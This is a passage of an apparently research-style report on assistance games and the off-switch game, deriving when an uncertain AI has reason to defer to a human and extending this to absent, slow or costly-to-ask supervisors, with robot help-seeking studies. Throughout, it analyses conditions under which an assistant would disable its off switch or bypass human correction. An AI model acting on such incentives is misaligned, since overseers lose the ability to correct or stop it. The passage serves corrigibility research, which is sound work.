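# Assistance games and the available human: when an uncertain AI still has reason to ask or defer

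## The off-switch game and what its proof assumes about the human

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which an AI assistant helps a human whose preferences it doesn't fully know. Both players receive the same payoff, which is determined by the human's preferences. Because only the human knows these preferences at the start, the assistant does best by learning about them while it helps her. Researchers use assistance games to study when an AI system's own objective would give it a reason to consult people, accept correction or let them shut it down.

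*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the general definition of an assistance game, which it called a CIRL game. The name refers to inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's goals from her behaviour. Inference alone doesn't stop a robot from adopting those goals as its own. In the paper's example, a robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee for itself. In a CIRL game the robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what her reward is. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) explains that later papers switched to "assistance games" because "cooperative" already has a different technical meaning in game theory.

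Formally, a parameter θ encodes the human's preferences. θ and the starting state of the world are drawn from a probability distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At every step both players observe the state s, then the human chooses an action a_H and the assistant chooses an action a_R. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The optimal solution is the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward.

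Because the human and the robot share a payoff, the human has a reason to teach the robot what she values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a human and a robot who make paperclips and staples, where θ is the value of a paperclip to her and 1 − θ the value of a staple. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.52 and she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that infers from two paperclips that she prefers them will make 90 more, worth 46.8, whereas one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

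Researchers still use the framework. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces it to the CIRL paper and to earlier work by Alan Fern and colleagues on hidden goals. It extends the framework from toy problems with around ten reward parameters or fewer to an environment with about 10^400 possible settings of θ. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), only the human observes θ, as before, and the robot maintains and updates a probability distribution over it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets θ change from one round to the next.

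### Three moves and a payoff table

An AI system with almost any fixed goal has a reason to avoid shutdown because, as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether the system still has that reason when its goal is the human's utility and it is unsure what that utility is. Their game is nearly the smallest assistance game in which this question can arise.

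The assistant is considering a single action, which has some value U for the human, positive or negative. The human knows U, while the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The assistant moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which has value 0 in the model. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow or stop it.

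| Assistant's move | Human stops the action | Human allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Act | U | U |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

To work out what deferring is worth, the assistant needs a prediction of the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write this as a function π(U), the probability that she allows an action whose value to her is U. Acting is then worth E[U], the expected value of the action under the assistant's belief, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth E[π(U)·U], since the action's value counts only in the cases where she lets it through. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the margin by which deferring beats the better of the other two moves:

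Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is the assistant's best move when Δ is positive, but when Δ is negative, the assistant does better by acting if E[U] is positive or by switching itself off if E[U] is negative.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Switching off is worth 0. If the human always allows the action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad, deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. So Δ = 8 − 4 = 4.

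### Why deferring to a rational human never costs anything

The central result of the off-switch paper, Theorem 1, is that if the human is rational, Δ is never negative, whatever the assistant believes about U. If the assistant also thinks U could be positive or negative, Δ is strictly positive and deferring is the only optimal move.

The proof is short. Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the same result as subtracting each in turn and keeping the smaller difference, so the definition of Δ becomes

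Δ = min( E[π(U)·U] − E[U], E[π(U)·U] )
  = min( E[−U·(1 − π(U))], E[U·π(U)] )

The expression E[−U·(1 − π(U))] is the gain from deferring instead of acting, and E[U·π(U)] is the gain from deferring instead of switching off. Now let the human be rational, meaning that π(U) = 1 when U ≥ 0 and π(U) = 0 when U < 0. In the gain over acting, the factor 1 − π(U) removes every case in which the action is good, and only the bad cases remain. In the gain over switching off, the factor π(U) removes every bad case. Hence

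Δ = min( E[−U | U < 0]·Pr(U < 0), E[U | U > 0]·Pr(U > 0) )

One of these quantities is the expected harm that the human's veto prevents, and the other is the expected benefit that her permission lets through. Neither can be negative, so their minimum can't be either, and it is positive if good and bad actions both have positive probability. In the numerical case, the harm prevented is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the benefit let through is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the minimum is the Δ = 4 found above.

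The argument holds even for an assistant that is 99% sure the action is good, though its incentive to defer is then small. If the action is worth +10 with probability p and −20 otherwise, the incentive is Δ = min(20(1 − p), 10p). This is largest at p = 2/3, where it is about 6.7, and falls to 0.2 at p = 0.99.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells and extends an example of Russell's that has the same pattern. An assistant, Rob, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob's belief about her utility is uniform between −40 and 60, booking outright is worth 10 and deferring is worth 18. If the belief is uniform between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5. Rob should still defer, but the gain from deferring falls from 8 to 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern with a bell-shaped belief about U, where Δ grows with the spread of the belief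 and shrinks as its mean moves away from zero in either direction.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined whether designers should make assistants as uncertain as they can. In their model, a designer programs an assistant for unknown customers. Each customer gives a noisy indication of her utility, and the designer can have the assistant treat that indication as noisier than it is. Doing so raises Δ, but the assistant produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. Uncertainty beyond that point lowers the value, more steeply when the assistant has more actions to choose between, so the loss seems to grow with the complexity of the task.

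### Deferring and the value of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to the decision-theory theorem that free information never has negative expected value. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out because of what the decision maker learns first. I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in an unpublished note in the 1920s.

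Take someone who must choose one of several acts a. She can choose now, or first observe at no charge which of several results e has occurred, and then choose. Good's theorem is the inequality

Σ_e Pr(e)·max_a E[value of a | e] ≥ max_a E[value of a]

On the left she picks the best act for each result, while on the right she picks one act for all of them. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow explain the proof with a tax analogy: a government that may choose the best tax regime for each US state separately can always do at least as well as one that must impose a single regime on the whole country, because it can still choose the same regime everywhere. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the gain is zero only if every result would lead to the same act or the decision maker is already sure of the result.

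In the off-switch game, the AI observes the human's decision. With probability 0.8 she allows the action, so the AI learns that the action is worth 10 and that acting is best. With probability 0.2 she stops it, so the AI learns that the action is worth −20 and that staying off is best. The expected value is 8 if the AI chooses after observing her decision and 4 if it chooses before, so the value of the information is 4, the same as Δ.

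The match depends on the human being perfect. An assistant that defers lets her decision settle what happens, while one that asks gets information from her and then makes the choice itself. Good's theorem is about asking. As Neth observes, an assistant that defers gives up the option of hearing a refusal and going ahead anyway. With a perfect human that option is worthless, since the assistant would follow her answer regardless. Once her answers can mislead, a free question still has non-negative value for the assistant, but deferring may have negative value. Such an assistant would have good reason to listen but sometimes also reason to overrule what it heard, which gives humans much less control than Theorem 1 appears to guarantee.

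"Free" is also a strict condition, which for Ahmed and Salow excludes every cost in money, time and opportunity. Making the observation must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up before it is needed.

Good's theorem also requires that the decision maker maximise expected utility and be certain that she will update her beliefs by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for learning from evidence. Neth doubts that AI systems will satisfy either condition. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may rationally refuse free evidence because the evidence could mislead it. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable, and an agent that assigns even a small probability to updating wrongly can face situations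 in which ignoring evidence has higher expected utility. These objections don't affect the algebra of Theorem 1, but they limit the range of machines it applies to.

### A random human and a certain assistant

Theorem 1 assumes that the assistant is uncertain and that the human's decision tracks U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show what happens when either assumption fails.

If the human's decision does not depend on U, she allows the action with some fixed probability p whether it is good or bad, and is in effect a chance node in the game. Deferring is then worth p·E[U], which lies between 0, the value of switching off, and E[U], the value of acting. Deferring can therefore tie with the better of those two options but never beat it. In the numerical case with p = 0.8, deferring is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and Δ = −0.8.

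The perfect human also allows the action 80% of the time. Someone who merely counted approvals could not tell her from the random one, yet deferring to her is worth 8 and deferring to the random human 3.2. A standard identity locates the difference:

E[π(U)·U] = E[π(U)]·E[U] + Cov(π(U), U)

The product on the right is the value of deferring if the human approved at the same rate but at random. The covariance measures how much her permission varies with the action's value to her. It is zero for the random human and 4.8 for the perfect one. Since the product alone never exceeds max(E[U], 0), Δ can be positive only if the covariance is positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an assistant has no reason to leave itself open to a random failure, such as a lightning strike, and has reason to let the human switch it off only to the extent that her pressing the switch is evidence about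 U.

Now keep the human and remove the doubt. Let the assistant be certain that U equals some number u. The expectations disappear and the definition gives Δ = u·π(u) − max(u, 0), so that

- if u ≥ 0, Δ = −u·(1 − π(u));
- if u < 0, Δ = u·π(u).

Neither expression can be above zero. Each equals zero when the human makes the right choice for certain, allowing the action if u is positive and stopping it if u is negative. This is Corollary 1 of the paper: for an assistant that is certain, deferring is optimal if and only if the human is rational. (The formula printed with the corollary in the preprint, Equation 4, attaches each expression to the opposite sign of u. Read that way Δ could never be negative, which contradicts the corollary, so the slip seems to be one of typesetting.)

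Even with a rational human, an assistant that is certain of an action's value is merely indifferent between acting and deferring. If the human wrongly stops one good action in twenty, an assistant that is sure the action is worth +10 calculates Δ = −10 × 0.05 = −0.5 and acts. It makes the same calculation if the action is in fact worth −20, and so bypasses the person who could have corrected it. This is the case for building doubt into the objective, but the doubt must cover the action in question. An assistant that is unsure about many things but wrongly sure about this action has no incentive to defer on it.

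### What the human's single move takes for granted

Some premises of Theorem 1 concern the set-up as a whole. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) attribute the result to the assistant's uncertainty combined with a payoff that both players share exactly, and they note the standard assumption that both players know the structure of the game. The game also lasts only one round. Freedman and Gleave list this, the human's rationality and free feedback as three assumptions whose failure can remove the assistant's incentive to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a further assumption, that the human's decision is the assistant's only source of information about U. If it had another source, the assistant might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of another source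 as just as much a condition of the result as calibrated uncertainty and an informative human.

The other premises concern the human, and they are easy to miss because she appears in the game only as the two columns of a table.

The proof assumes that the human always responds. The game's table has columns for "stops" and "allows" but none for silence. In the formula, π(U) is the probability that she allows the action, and the remaining probability is all deliberate refusal. *The Oversight Game* (2025) makes the assumption explicit. In its more general model, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to oversee. The off-switch game is a special case of this model only under several restrictions, one of which is that the human oversees with probability 1 whenever the AI asks.

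The proof assumes that the human responds in time. If she allows an action, the payoff is U, the same as if the assistant had acted at once, so the action must be worth as much after the wait as before it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) mentions stock trading in milliseconds as a setting where people cannot process the available data fast enough to decide well. There the action would probably lose its value long before anyone had read the request.

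The two equal entries in the table, for acting alone and for acting with permission, also mean that getting her response doesn't lower the payoff. Garber and colleagues point this out and credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the main results depend on it. In the numerical case, the incentive to defer is 4. If the interruption, the wait and the human's effort are together expected to lower the payoff by more than that, the assistant does better to act. For Rob and the hotel that Alice very probably likes, the incentive was 0.5.

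The proof assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. Her policy π takes U itself as its input, whereas a real person would have only an estimate of U, based on what she can see of the assistant's plan. In Wängberg and colleagues' version of the game, Nature moves first and sets U, which only the human observes. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes the human in CIRL as "a full information agent" and uses this property to exponentially reduce the computation needed to solve the games. This may be the least natural of the proof's assumptions for capable AI systems, since such a system will often know things about its own plan that the person approving it does not. Garber and colleagues show that an assistant can then have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

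The proof also assumes that the human acts on what she knows. Under the rational policy, her probability of allowing an action jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, so she never refuses a slightly good action or allows a slightly bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relax this assumption in the same paper by modeling a human who errs more often when little is at stake. Knowing and choosing can fail separately. A person may know that an action is bad for her and still press "allow" out of habit or haste, or because she has already answered many requests that morning.

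## The absent human: what happens when no answer comes

The human in the off-switch game always answers. Real people sleep, travel and mute their notifications, so an assistant that announces an action and waits may hear nothing. Whether the assistant still has reason to defer depends on how likely the person is to answer and what happens if they don't.

Let a be the human's availability, the probability that she responds in time for the response to be useful. If she doesn't, the assistant follows a default. It either stays idle, as if she had stopped the action, or goes ahead, as if she had allowed it. The formulas below were derived for this report and are not a published result. They start from the payoff table of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and still assume that the human is rational, but allow her to be unavailable. They also assume that the assistant knows a, and that the human's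 absence is independent of U, the value of the action to her.

### Staying idle or going ahead

If a rational human answers, deferring is worth E[U⁺], where U⁺ equals U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. If she doesn't answer and the assistant stays idle, deferring is worth 0. Hence

Δ = a·E[U⁺] − max(E[U], 0)

In the running example, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, so E[U⁺] is 8 and acting at once is worth 4. If the human answers with probability a, deferring is worth 8a, so the incentive to defer is 8a − 4. This incentive is 4 when she always answers and falls to zero at a = 0.5. If the assistant expects an answer only 40% of the time, deferring is worth 3.2, so it does better to act at once.

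More generally, an assistant that would otherwise act defers only if a is above E[U]/E[U⁺]. This threshold rises towards 1 as the assistant becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth +10, the threshold is 9.7/9.9, or about 0.98. For Rob, the hotel-booking assistant in Neth's example, the threshold is 0.56 when he is quite unsure what Alice wants and 0.99 when she very probably likes the hotel. In the second case, Rob would not defer to Alice if she missed two requests in a hundred.

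Now let the assistant go ahead if it hears nothing. Silence then leads to the same result as acting at once, and

Δ = a·E[U⁺] + (1 − a)·E[U] − max(E[U], 0)

In the running example, deferring is worth 8a + 4(1 − a) = 4 + 4a, where a is the probability that the human answers. Deferring is better than acting whenever a is above zero, because the assistant loses nothing by announcing a plan that it will carry out anyway unless someone objects. But if the action is bad, the assistant still takes it whenever nobody answers.

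The idle default is safer if the human is usually there. At a = 0.6 the assistant defers under both defaults, and the bad action never runs under the idle default but runs in 8% of all cases under the go-ahead default. At a = 0.4 the go-ahead default is safer. The idle default now gives the assistant a reason to bypass the human, so the bad action runs in all 20% of cases in which the action is bad. Under the go-ahead default the assistant still defers, and the human catches two in five of the bad actions, which leaves 12%. A designer who chooses the idle default for a supervisor who is often absent can therefore end up with less oversight if the assistant can bypass her.

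Going ahead becomes the riskier default when the action is probably bad. Suppose the action is worth +20 with probability 0.2 and −10 with probability 0.8. Its expected value is −4, so without the human the assistant would switch itself off. Idling when no answer comes therefore loses nothing, and Δ = 4a. With a go-ahead default, deferring is worth 4a − 4(1 − a) = 8a − 4. If a is below 0.5, the assistant does better to switch itself off than to announce the action and proceed if no one answers.

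So far, inaction has had a value of 0, but in an emergency it can do harm. If a pipe is leaking, for example, every minute an assistant waits to close the valve adds to the damage. Suppose that in the running example every outcome in which the action doesn't happen is worth −6, whether the assistant idles, switches itself off or obeys a refusal. A human who answers still stops the bad action, because −6 is better than −20, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8 if she answers and −6 if she doesn't. If she answers with probability a, deferring is worth 12.8a − 6 on average, which exceeds the 4 from acting only if a is above about 0.78.

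| Case | Δ if the assistant idles after silence | Δ if it goes ahead after silence |
|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.8, −20 with probability 0.2 | 8a − 4 (acts at once if a < 0.5) | 4a |
| +20 with probability 0.2, −10 with probability 0.8 | 4a | 8a − 4 (switches itself off if a < 0.5) |
| First case, with inaction costing 6 | 12.8a − 10 (acts at once if a < 0.78) | 2.8a |

One rule produces all six entries. Let Δ₀ be the incentive to defer to a human who always answers, and let L be the loss when the default outcome replaces the assistant's own best choice. Then

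Δ = a·Δ₀ − (1 − a)·L

and the assistant defers only if a > L/(Δ₀ + L). If the default is what the assistant would have done anyway, L is zero and so is the threshold. The emergency raises the threshold in two ways. Idling in place of acting now loses 10 instead of 4, and the human's veto is worth only 2.8 instead of 4, because stopping the action has a cost of its own.

With the same loss of 6, idling can be worse than acting even when the action is probably bad. Acting is worth −4 and switching off −6, so the assistant prefers acting to switching off, and it defers only if a is above about 0.38. If the human is less available than that, the assistant acts without waiting for her view, even though it believes the action is harmful with probability 0.8.

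### What silence tells the assistant

An absence that is independent of U works like a random switch-off. Under the idle default, the action runs with probability a·π(U), where a is the probability that the human is available and π(U) is the probability that she allows the action if she answers. Under the go-ahead default, it runs with probability 1 − a·(1 − π(U)). In both cases, the covariance between the action's value and its chance of running is a times what it would be if she always answered, or 4.8a in the running example. The default therefore changes how often the action runs, while availability determines how closely its chance of running tracks its value. At a = 0 the human's judgement has no effect, and she becomes the chance node to which an assistant never has a positive incentive to defer.

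The default outcome determines what the assistant does after silence, but not what it should believe. If the human is equally likely to miss a good proposal and a bad one, silence is no evidence of the proposal's quality. The assistant's expected value for the action stays at 4, even if the default requires it to stay idle. An assistant that counted such silences as refusals would lower its estimates of actions that nobody had looked at.

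But whether people answer often depends on what they are asked. Some supervisors reply promptly to requests they like and put off the awkward ones. Suppose one answers 90% of the time when the action is good and 30% when it is bad. Silence then lowers the action's expected value from 4 to about −9, and the assistant should treat it as a refusal. Other supervisors speak up mainly to object. If the two rates are reversed, silence raises the expected value to about 9, which is close to consent. In the running example, the assistant initially thinks the action is four times as likely to be good as bad, and acting has an expected value of zero when it is twice as likely. Silence should therefore stop the assistant from acting only if it is more than twice as likely after a bad proposal as after a good one.

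Reading silence as consent is risky because the assistant can't tell a person who saw the request and doesn't mind from one who never saw it. Suppose the supervisor who mainly speaks up to object sees only half of the requests. The expected value after silence is then about 5.8, rather than the 9 it would be if she saw them all. That is still enough to act on, but an assistant that believes she sees every request will be overconfident whenever she is away.

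If no answer comes, an assistant that asked instead of deferring can do whatever looks best given what it already knows. If absence is unrelated to U, a free question is worth a·Δ₀, which is never negative, so the availability threshold disappears. But the human loses the veto she has when an assistant defers and does nothing by default, because her absence no longer blocks the action.

### Robots that plan for an empty office

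Roboticists have studied the absent human as a practical problem. A robot that loses track of its position in a corridor can ask someone in a nearby office where it is, but that person may be out. The robots in this work ask for help but don't defer, so they still make the decision themselves and fall back on their own plans when nobody responds.

Most of the models are partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs, in which an agent must act without seeing the full state of the world. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022) give the standard definition in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*. A POMDP specifies the possible states, actions and observations, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation in each state, and the reward for each action in each state. The agent starts with a probability distribution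 over states, called its belief, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. A solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every belief, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. In a textbook case, an agent faces two doors, with a treasure behind one and a tiger behind the other. The reward is 10 for finding the treasure, −100 for finding the tiger and −1 for listening, which gives the right answer 85% of the time. Asking a person for help is like listening, except that the person may not answer.

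In an oracular POMDP, a question never goes unanswered. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) describes this model and credits it to a 2007 paper by Armstrong-Crews and Veloso. It adds to the ordinary POMDP an oracle that will tell the robot its true state from anywhere, always correctly, for a constant penalty. The robot follows the best plan that involves no questions, and asks only when the penalty for asking is lower than the expected loss from carrying on in doubt.

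Rosenthal and colleagues replace the oracle with the people who happen to work in the building. In their human observation provider POMDP, or HOP-POMDP, each location s may have a person with an availability α_s, an accuracy η_s and a cost of being asked λ_s. A question at s has three kinds of result:

- with probability α_s·η_s, the correct location;
- with probability α_s·(1 − η_s), a wrong one;
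- with probability 1 − α_s, a "null observation", meaning that the robot gets no reply before it stops waiting.

The policy covers where the robot should go and whom it should ask on the way. After a null observation, the robot takes its best action other than asking, because Rosenthal and colleagues assume that asking the same person again would bring nothing new, whereas averaging repeated readings helps with a noisy sensor.

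Silence can be informative in this model because availability differs from place to place. One of the test problems has two people, with availabilities of 0.7 and 0.4. If the robot is 75% sure that it is standing by the more available one and nobody replies, its confidence should fall to 60% by Bayes' rule.

Availability also changes the route a robot should take. Rosenthal and colleagues modelled part of their own building as a graph with 60 nodes, 37 of them offices, and used availability data from a study of 78 offices. The robot received a reward of 100 for reaching the laboratory and a penalty of 1 for each question. Its best policy was to skip the shortest path and take a longer one past offices where people were more often in. They conclude that this increases the number of successful trips, but for the building they report the choice of route, not the number of trips completed.

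A robot new to a building doesn't know who is usually in. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore had it estimate availability as it worked, sometimes choosing actions at random in order to learn. Starting from an assumed availability of zero, it arrived at estimates of 67% and 41% for people whose true figures were 70% and 40%. Learning reduced its average reward to 3.0, compared with 5.6 for a robot that knew the true values from the start. A robot that always followed its current best policy averaged 4.7, but earned very little when it started with the path past the less available person. The method is also less accurate when the robot is lost. If no one answers, the robot doesn't know who was absent, so it lowers its estimates for every place where it might be, including those where someone is always in.

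In a HOP-POMDP, a question that nobody answers carries no penalty. Rosenthal and colleagues reason that such a request didn't bother anyone, so the robot can take more risks in whom it approaches. If G is the expected gain from an answer, α_s the person's availability and λ_s the penalty for asking, then asking has an expected value of α_s·(G − λ_s). Apart from what silence reveals, availability therefore affects where the robot goes but not whether it should ask once it is there. The assumption fits an empty office better than one where a person hears the question but is too busy to reply. Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, found that people thought a robot less helpful when it interrupted them, even though their work suffered only slightly.

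Sometimes a robot can't continue its task without human help. The CoBot delivery robots in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012) have no arms and can't press lift buttons. If nobody is at the lift, the robot waits for a while and then goes to fetch someone from an office. It chooses the office by weighing the journey, the interruption and the chance that the occupant is out or unwilling and it has to try elsewhere. In simulations of two floors, robots that only waited at the lift took an average of 5 minutes to find help on one floor and 10 on the other. Robots that went straight to the offices almost always found help in under three minutes, but disturbed someone every time. Robots that waited first and then searched took longer than those that went straight to the offices but less time than those that only waited, and they visited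 half as many offices on one floor and 20% fewer on the other.

Availability changed quickly in the real building. In the first phase of the deployment, the robot only waited at the lift, and it found help after about a minute on average. This was much sooner than Rosenthal and Veloso had expected from the normal traffic, because curious people were following the robot around. By the second phase the novelty had worn off, and the robot waited an average of 190 seconds before it set off for the offices. An estimate of a from the first weeks of a deployment may therefore be too high for later use.

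### Does a more available human help more?

Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of availability directly in *HARPS*. Their system, Human-Assisted Robotic Planning and Sensing, guides a drone that searches for a moving target on the ground. A remote operator watches camera feeds, sketches landmarks on a map and answers questions such as whether the target is north of the farm. The operator responds with a fixed probability ξ (availability) and is right at a fixed rate η (accuracy), and the drone's planner treats both as known. At each step, the planner simulates many possible futures from the drone's current belief, then chooses a movement and whether to ask a question. The drone can keep flying while it asks, and it continues its own search if no answer comes.

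In HARPS, unlike in the HOP-POMDP, ξ is the same wherever the target is, so the drone learns nothing about the target from silence. HARPS also differs in that every question carries a penalty of 1, whether or not it is answered. The drone should therefore ask only if an answer is worth more than 1/ξ. If the operator responds half of the time, the answer has to be worth more than twice the penalty.

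In 250 simulated runs with an operator who was 90% available and 90% accurate, the drone caught the target 82% of the time, compared with 63% when it searched alone. Burks and colleagues then varied the operator's true availability from 0.3 to 0.95, and separately varied the availability the drone assumed. Averaged over the assumed values, the capture rate rose clearly with true availability, while the assumed value made little difference. When the true and assumed values matched, the effect was not strong, though each combination had only 50 runs. One would expect a gradual improvement from a robot that asks and has a reasonable plan of its own to fall back on.

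A study with 36 people gave a less clear result. Alone, the drone caught the target in 47.5% of 40 runs. (A table in the paper gives 45.5%, which isn't a whole number of runs.) It succeeded in 77.8% of runs with an operator who could only answer questions, and in 97.2% with one who could also volunteer information. On average, people answered 57% of the questions, and some said they found it hard to notice that the drone was asking. But the share of questions a person answered showed no clear relation to performance. One person caught the target in 188 seconds after answering 31% of the questions, and another in 168 seconds after answering 80%. People who gave more accurate information tended to catch the target sooner, though accuracy explained only about a tenth of the variation.

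Burks and colleagues conclude that the quality of information matters more than its quantity. That seems right for this task, but the study is weak evidence that availability is unimportant. Participants chose which questions to answer, and in two of their three sessions they could volunteer what they saw, so a person with a low response rate wasn't necessarily absent. The simulations are a better test because they set availability directly.

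### Learning when to call for help

In recent work, robots learn from experience when asking for help is worthwhile. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) studied robots that explore tunnels and other difficult terrain and sometimes get stuck. The problem is again a POMDP, but the robot has only two actions. It can continue alone or alert a human supervisor, who may then place a waypoint for it to follow. The hidden state includes the supervisor's expertise and whether her help would do any good at that moment. Jiang and colleagues trained the policy on records of 134 simulated missions. The policy also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after an intervention. After training, it sent most of its alerts when it predicted little progress alone, especially if it predicted good progress after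 an intervention.

When an alert goes unanswered, the training reward depends on whether the robot makes progress anyway. If it does, it loses 1 point because the alert was unnecessary. If it stays stuck, it gains 1 point because the alert was justified. The robot therefore learns whether it needed help, but not whether anyone was likely to give it. Taken at face value, the rule rewards a stuck robot for sending alerts when no one is there. An ignored alert from a stuck robot even scores better than one that brings unsuccessful help, which loses a point. This may do little harm if a supervisor is always on duty, but a robot trained this way has no obvious reason to stop sending alerts after the supervisor leaves.

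In the simulated tests, the supervisor always responded immediately, so availability was always 1. The learned policy explored more ground than three alternatives, including a fixed rule that sent an alert whenever the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds. Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors while checking the labels on objects it had detected, and they could ignore its alerts. With the learned policy, the robot sent an average of 10.7 alerts per ten-minute session and explored 678 square metres, compared with 17.0 alerts and 596 square metres with the fixed rule. An alert counted as successful if the person intervened and the robot then made progress before the next alert. The success rate was 0.63 for the learned policy and 0.47 for the fixed rule.

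Even with the learned policy, more than a third of the alerts achieved nothing. The measure doesn't separate alerts that people ignored from those that brought unhelpful advice, so it can't be used to estimate a. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out delayed and ignored alerts. Participants said alerts were most useful when the labelling task had taken their attention, because an alert reminded them to look at the robot again. All the formulas above take the human's availability as given, but for these participants it seems to have depended partly on the request itself.

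## The slow human and the price of a question

Asking can leave an assistant worse off even if the human answers perfectly, because the question takes up her time, the action may lose value before she replies, and her reply may come too late to change much. The query cost, c, is the loss to the human or the task from the question itself, however quickly she answers. The loss from waiting grows the longer the assistant delays the action. If the assistant starts work without waiting, it avoids that loss, but her answer is less useful because it can't change what the assistant has already done. The calculations below extend the running example and are not published results.

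The query cost, c, is the simplest of the three because it is subtracted directly from the incentive to defer, Δ. In the running example, Δ = 4 − c, so if c is above 4, the assistant acts without asking, even though the human would have answered immediately and correctly.

The query cost matters more if the human is often away. Suppose the assistant stays idle when she doesn't answer, and the query cost c applies whether or not she answers. Then Δ = 8a − 4 − c, so a query cost of 1 raises the minimum availability at which the assistant has reason to ask from 0.5 to about 0.63.

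### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Interface designers studied how much questions burden users long before anyone wrote about assistance games. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how to design software that shares work with its user. Its test case was LookOut, a program that analysed the emails people opened in Microsoft Outlook and offered to put appointments in their calendars. A text classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability p that the user wanted this help. Depending on p, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or drafted the appointment without asking.

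Horvitz gives each option one utility for the case in which the user wants the service and another for the case in which she doesn't. The expected utility of an option is

p·u(option, wanted) + (1 − p)·u(option, not wanted)

which is a straight line when plotted against p. If the user doesn't want the service, an unnecessary question usually bothers her less than an unnecessary action. If she does want it, a question is usually worse than simply getting on with the job. Asking is therefore best between two thresholds. Below the lower one the program should do nothing, and above the upper one it should act.

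The off-switch game has the same structure once questions have a price. Let the action be worth +10 with probability p and −20 otherwise. Doing nothing is worth 0, deferring is worth 10p − c and acting is worth 30p − 20, so the assistant defers if

c/10 < p < 1 − c/20

If asking doesn't reduce utility, the assistant defers for every p between 0 and 1, as Theorem 1 requires. If asking reduces utility by 1, the assistant defers only when p is between 0.1 and 0.95, and if the reduction is more than about 6.7, it never defers. The most confident assistants are the first to lose the incentive to defer, even when the reduction is small, so the human is least likely to get a chance to correct confident mistakes.

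The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, and the program can act on weaker evidence. How much a question bothers the user also depends on timing. LookOut recorded how long people spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. They spent longer on longer messages, so LookOut waited longer before offering help. A short delay can make a question less annoying, but the help may be less useful by then.

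If the user ignored the question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on p, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Doing nothing when the user doesn't answer is a sensible default if it leaves them with only a few extra clicks. But the formula for choosing between the three options doesn't include the time spent waiting for an answer.

### A question at every step

Freedman and Gleave test their three assumptions about the off-switch game by relaxing them one at a time. They call an assistant corrigible if it proposes its action instead of taking it, and switches itself off if the human says so. In their extended game, the assistant has several possible actions and can skip a round without switching off. It can also propose a conditional plan, whose later steps depend on what the human says. The human can tell the assistant to switch off but can't force it to.

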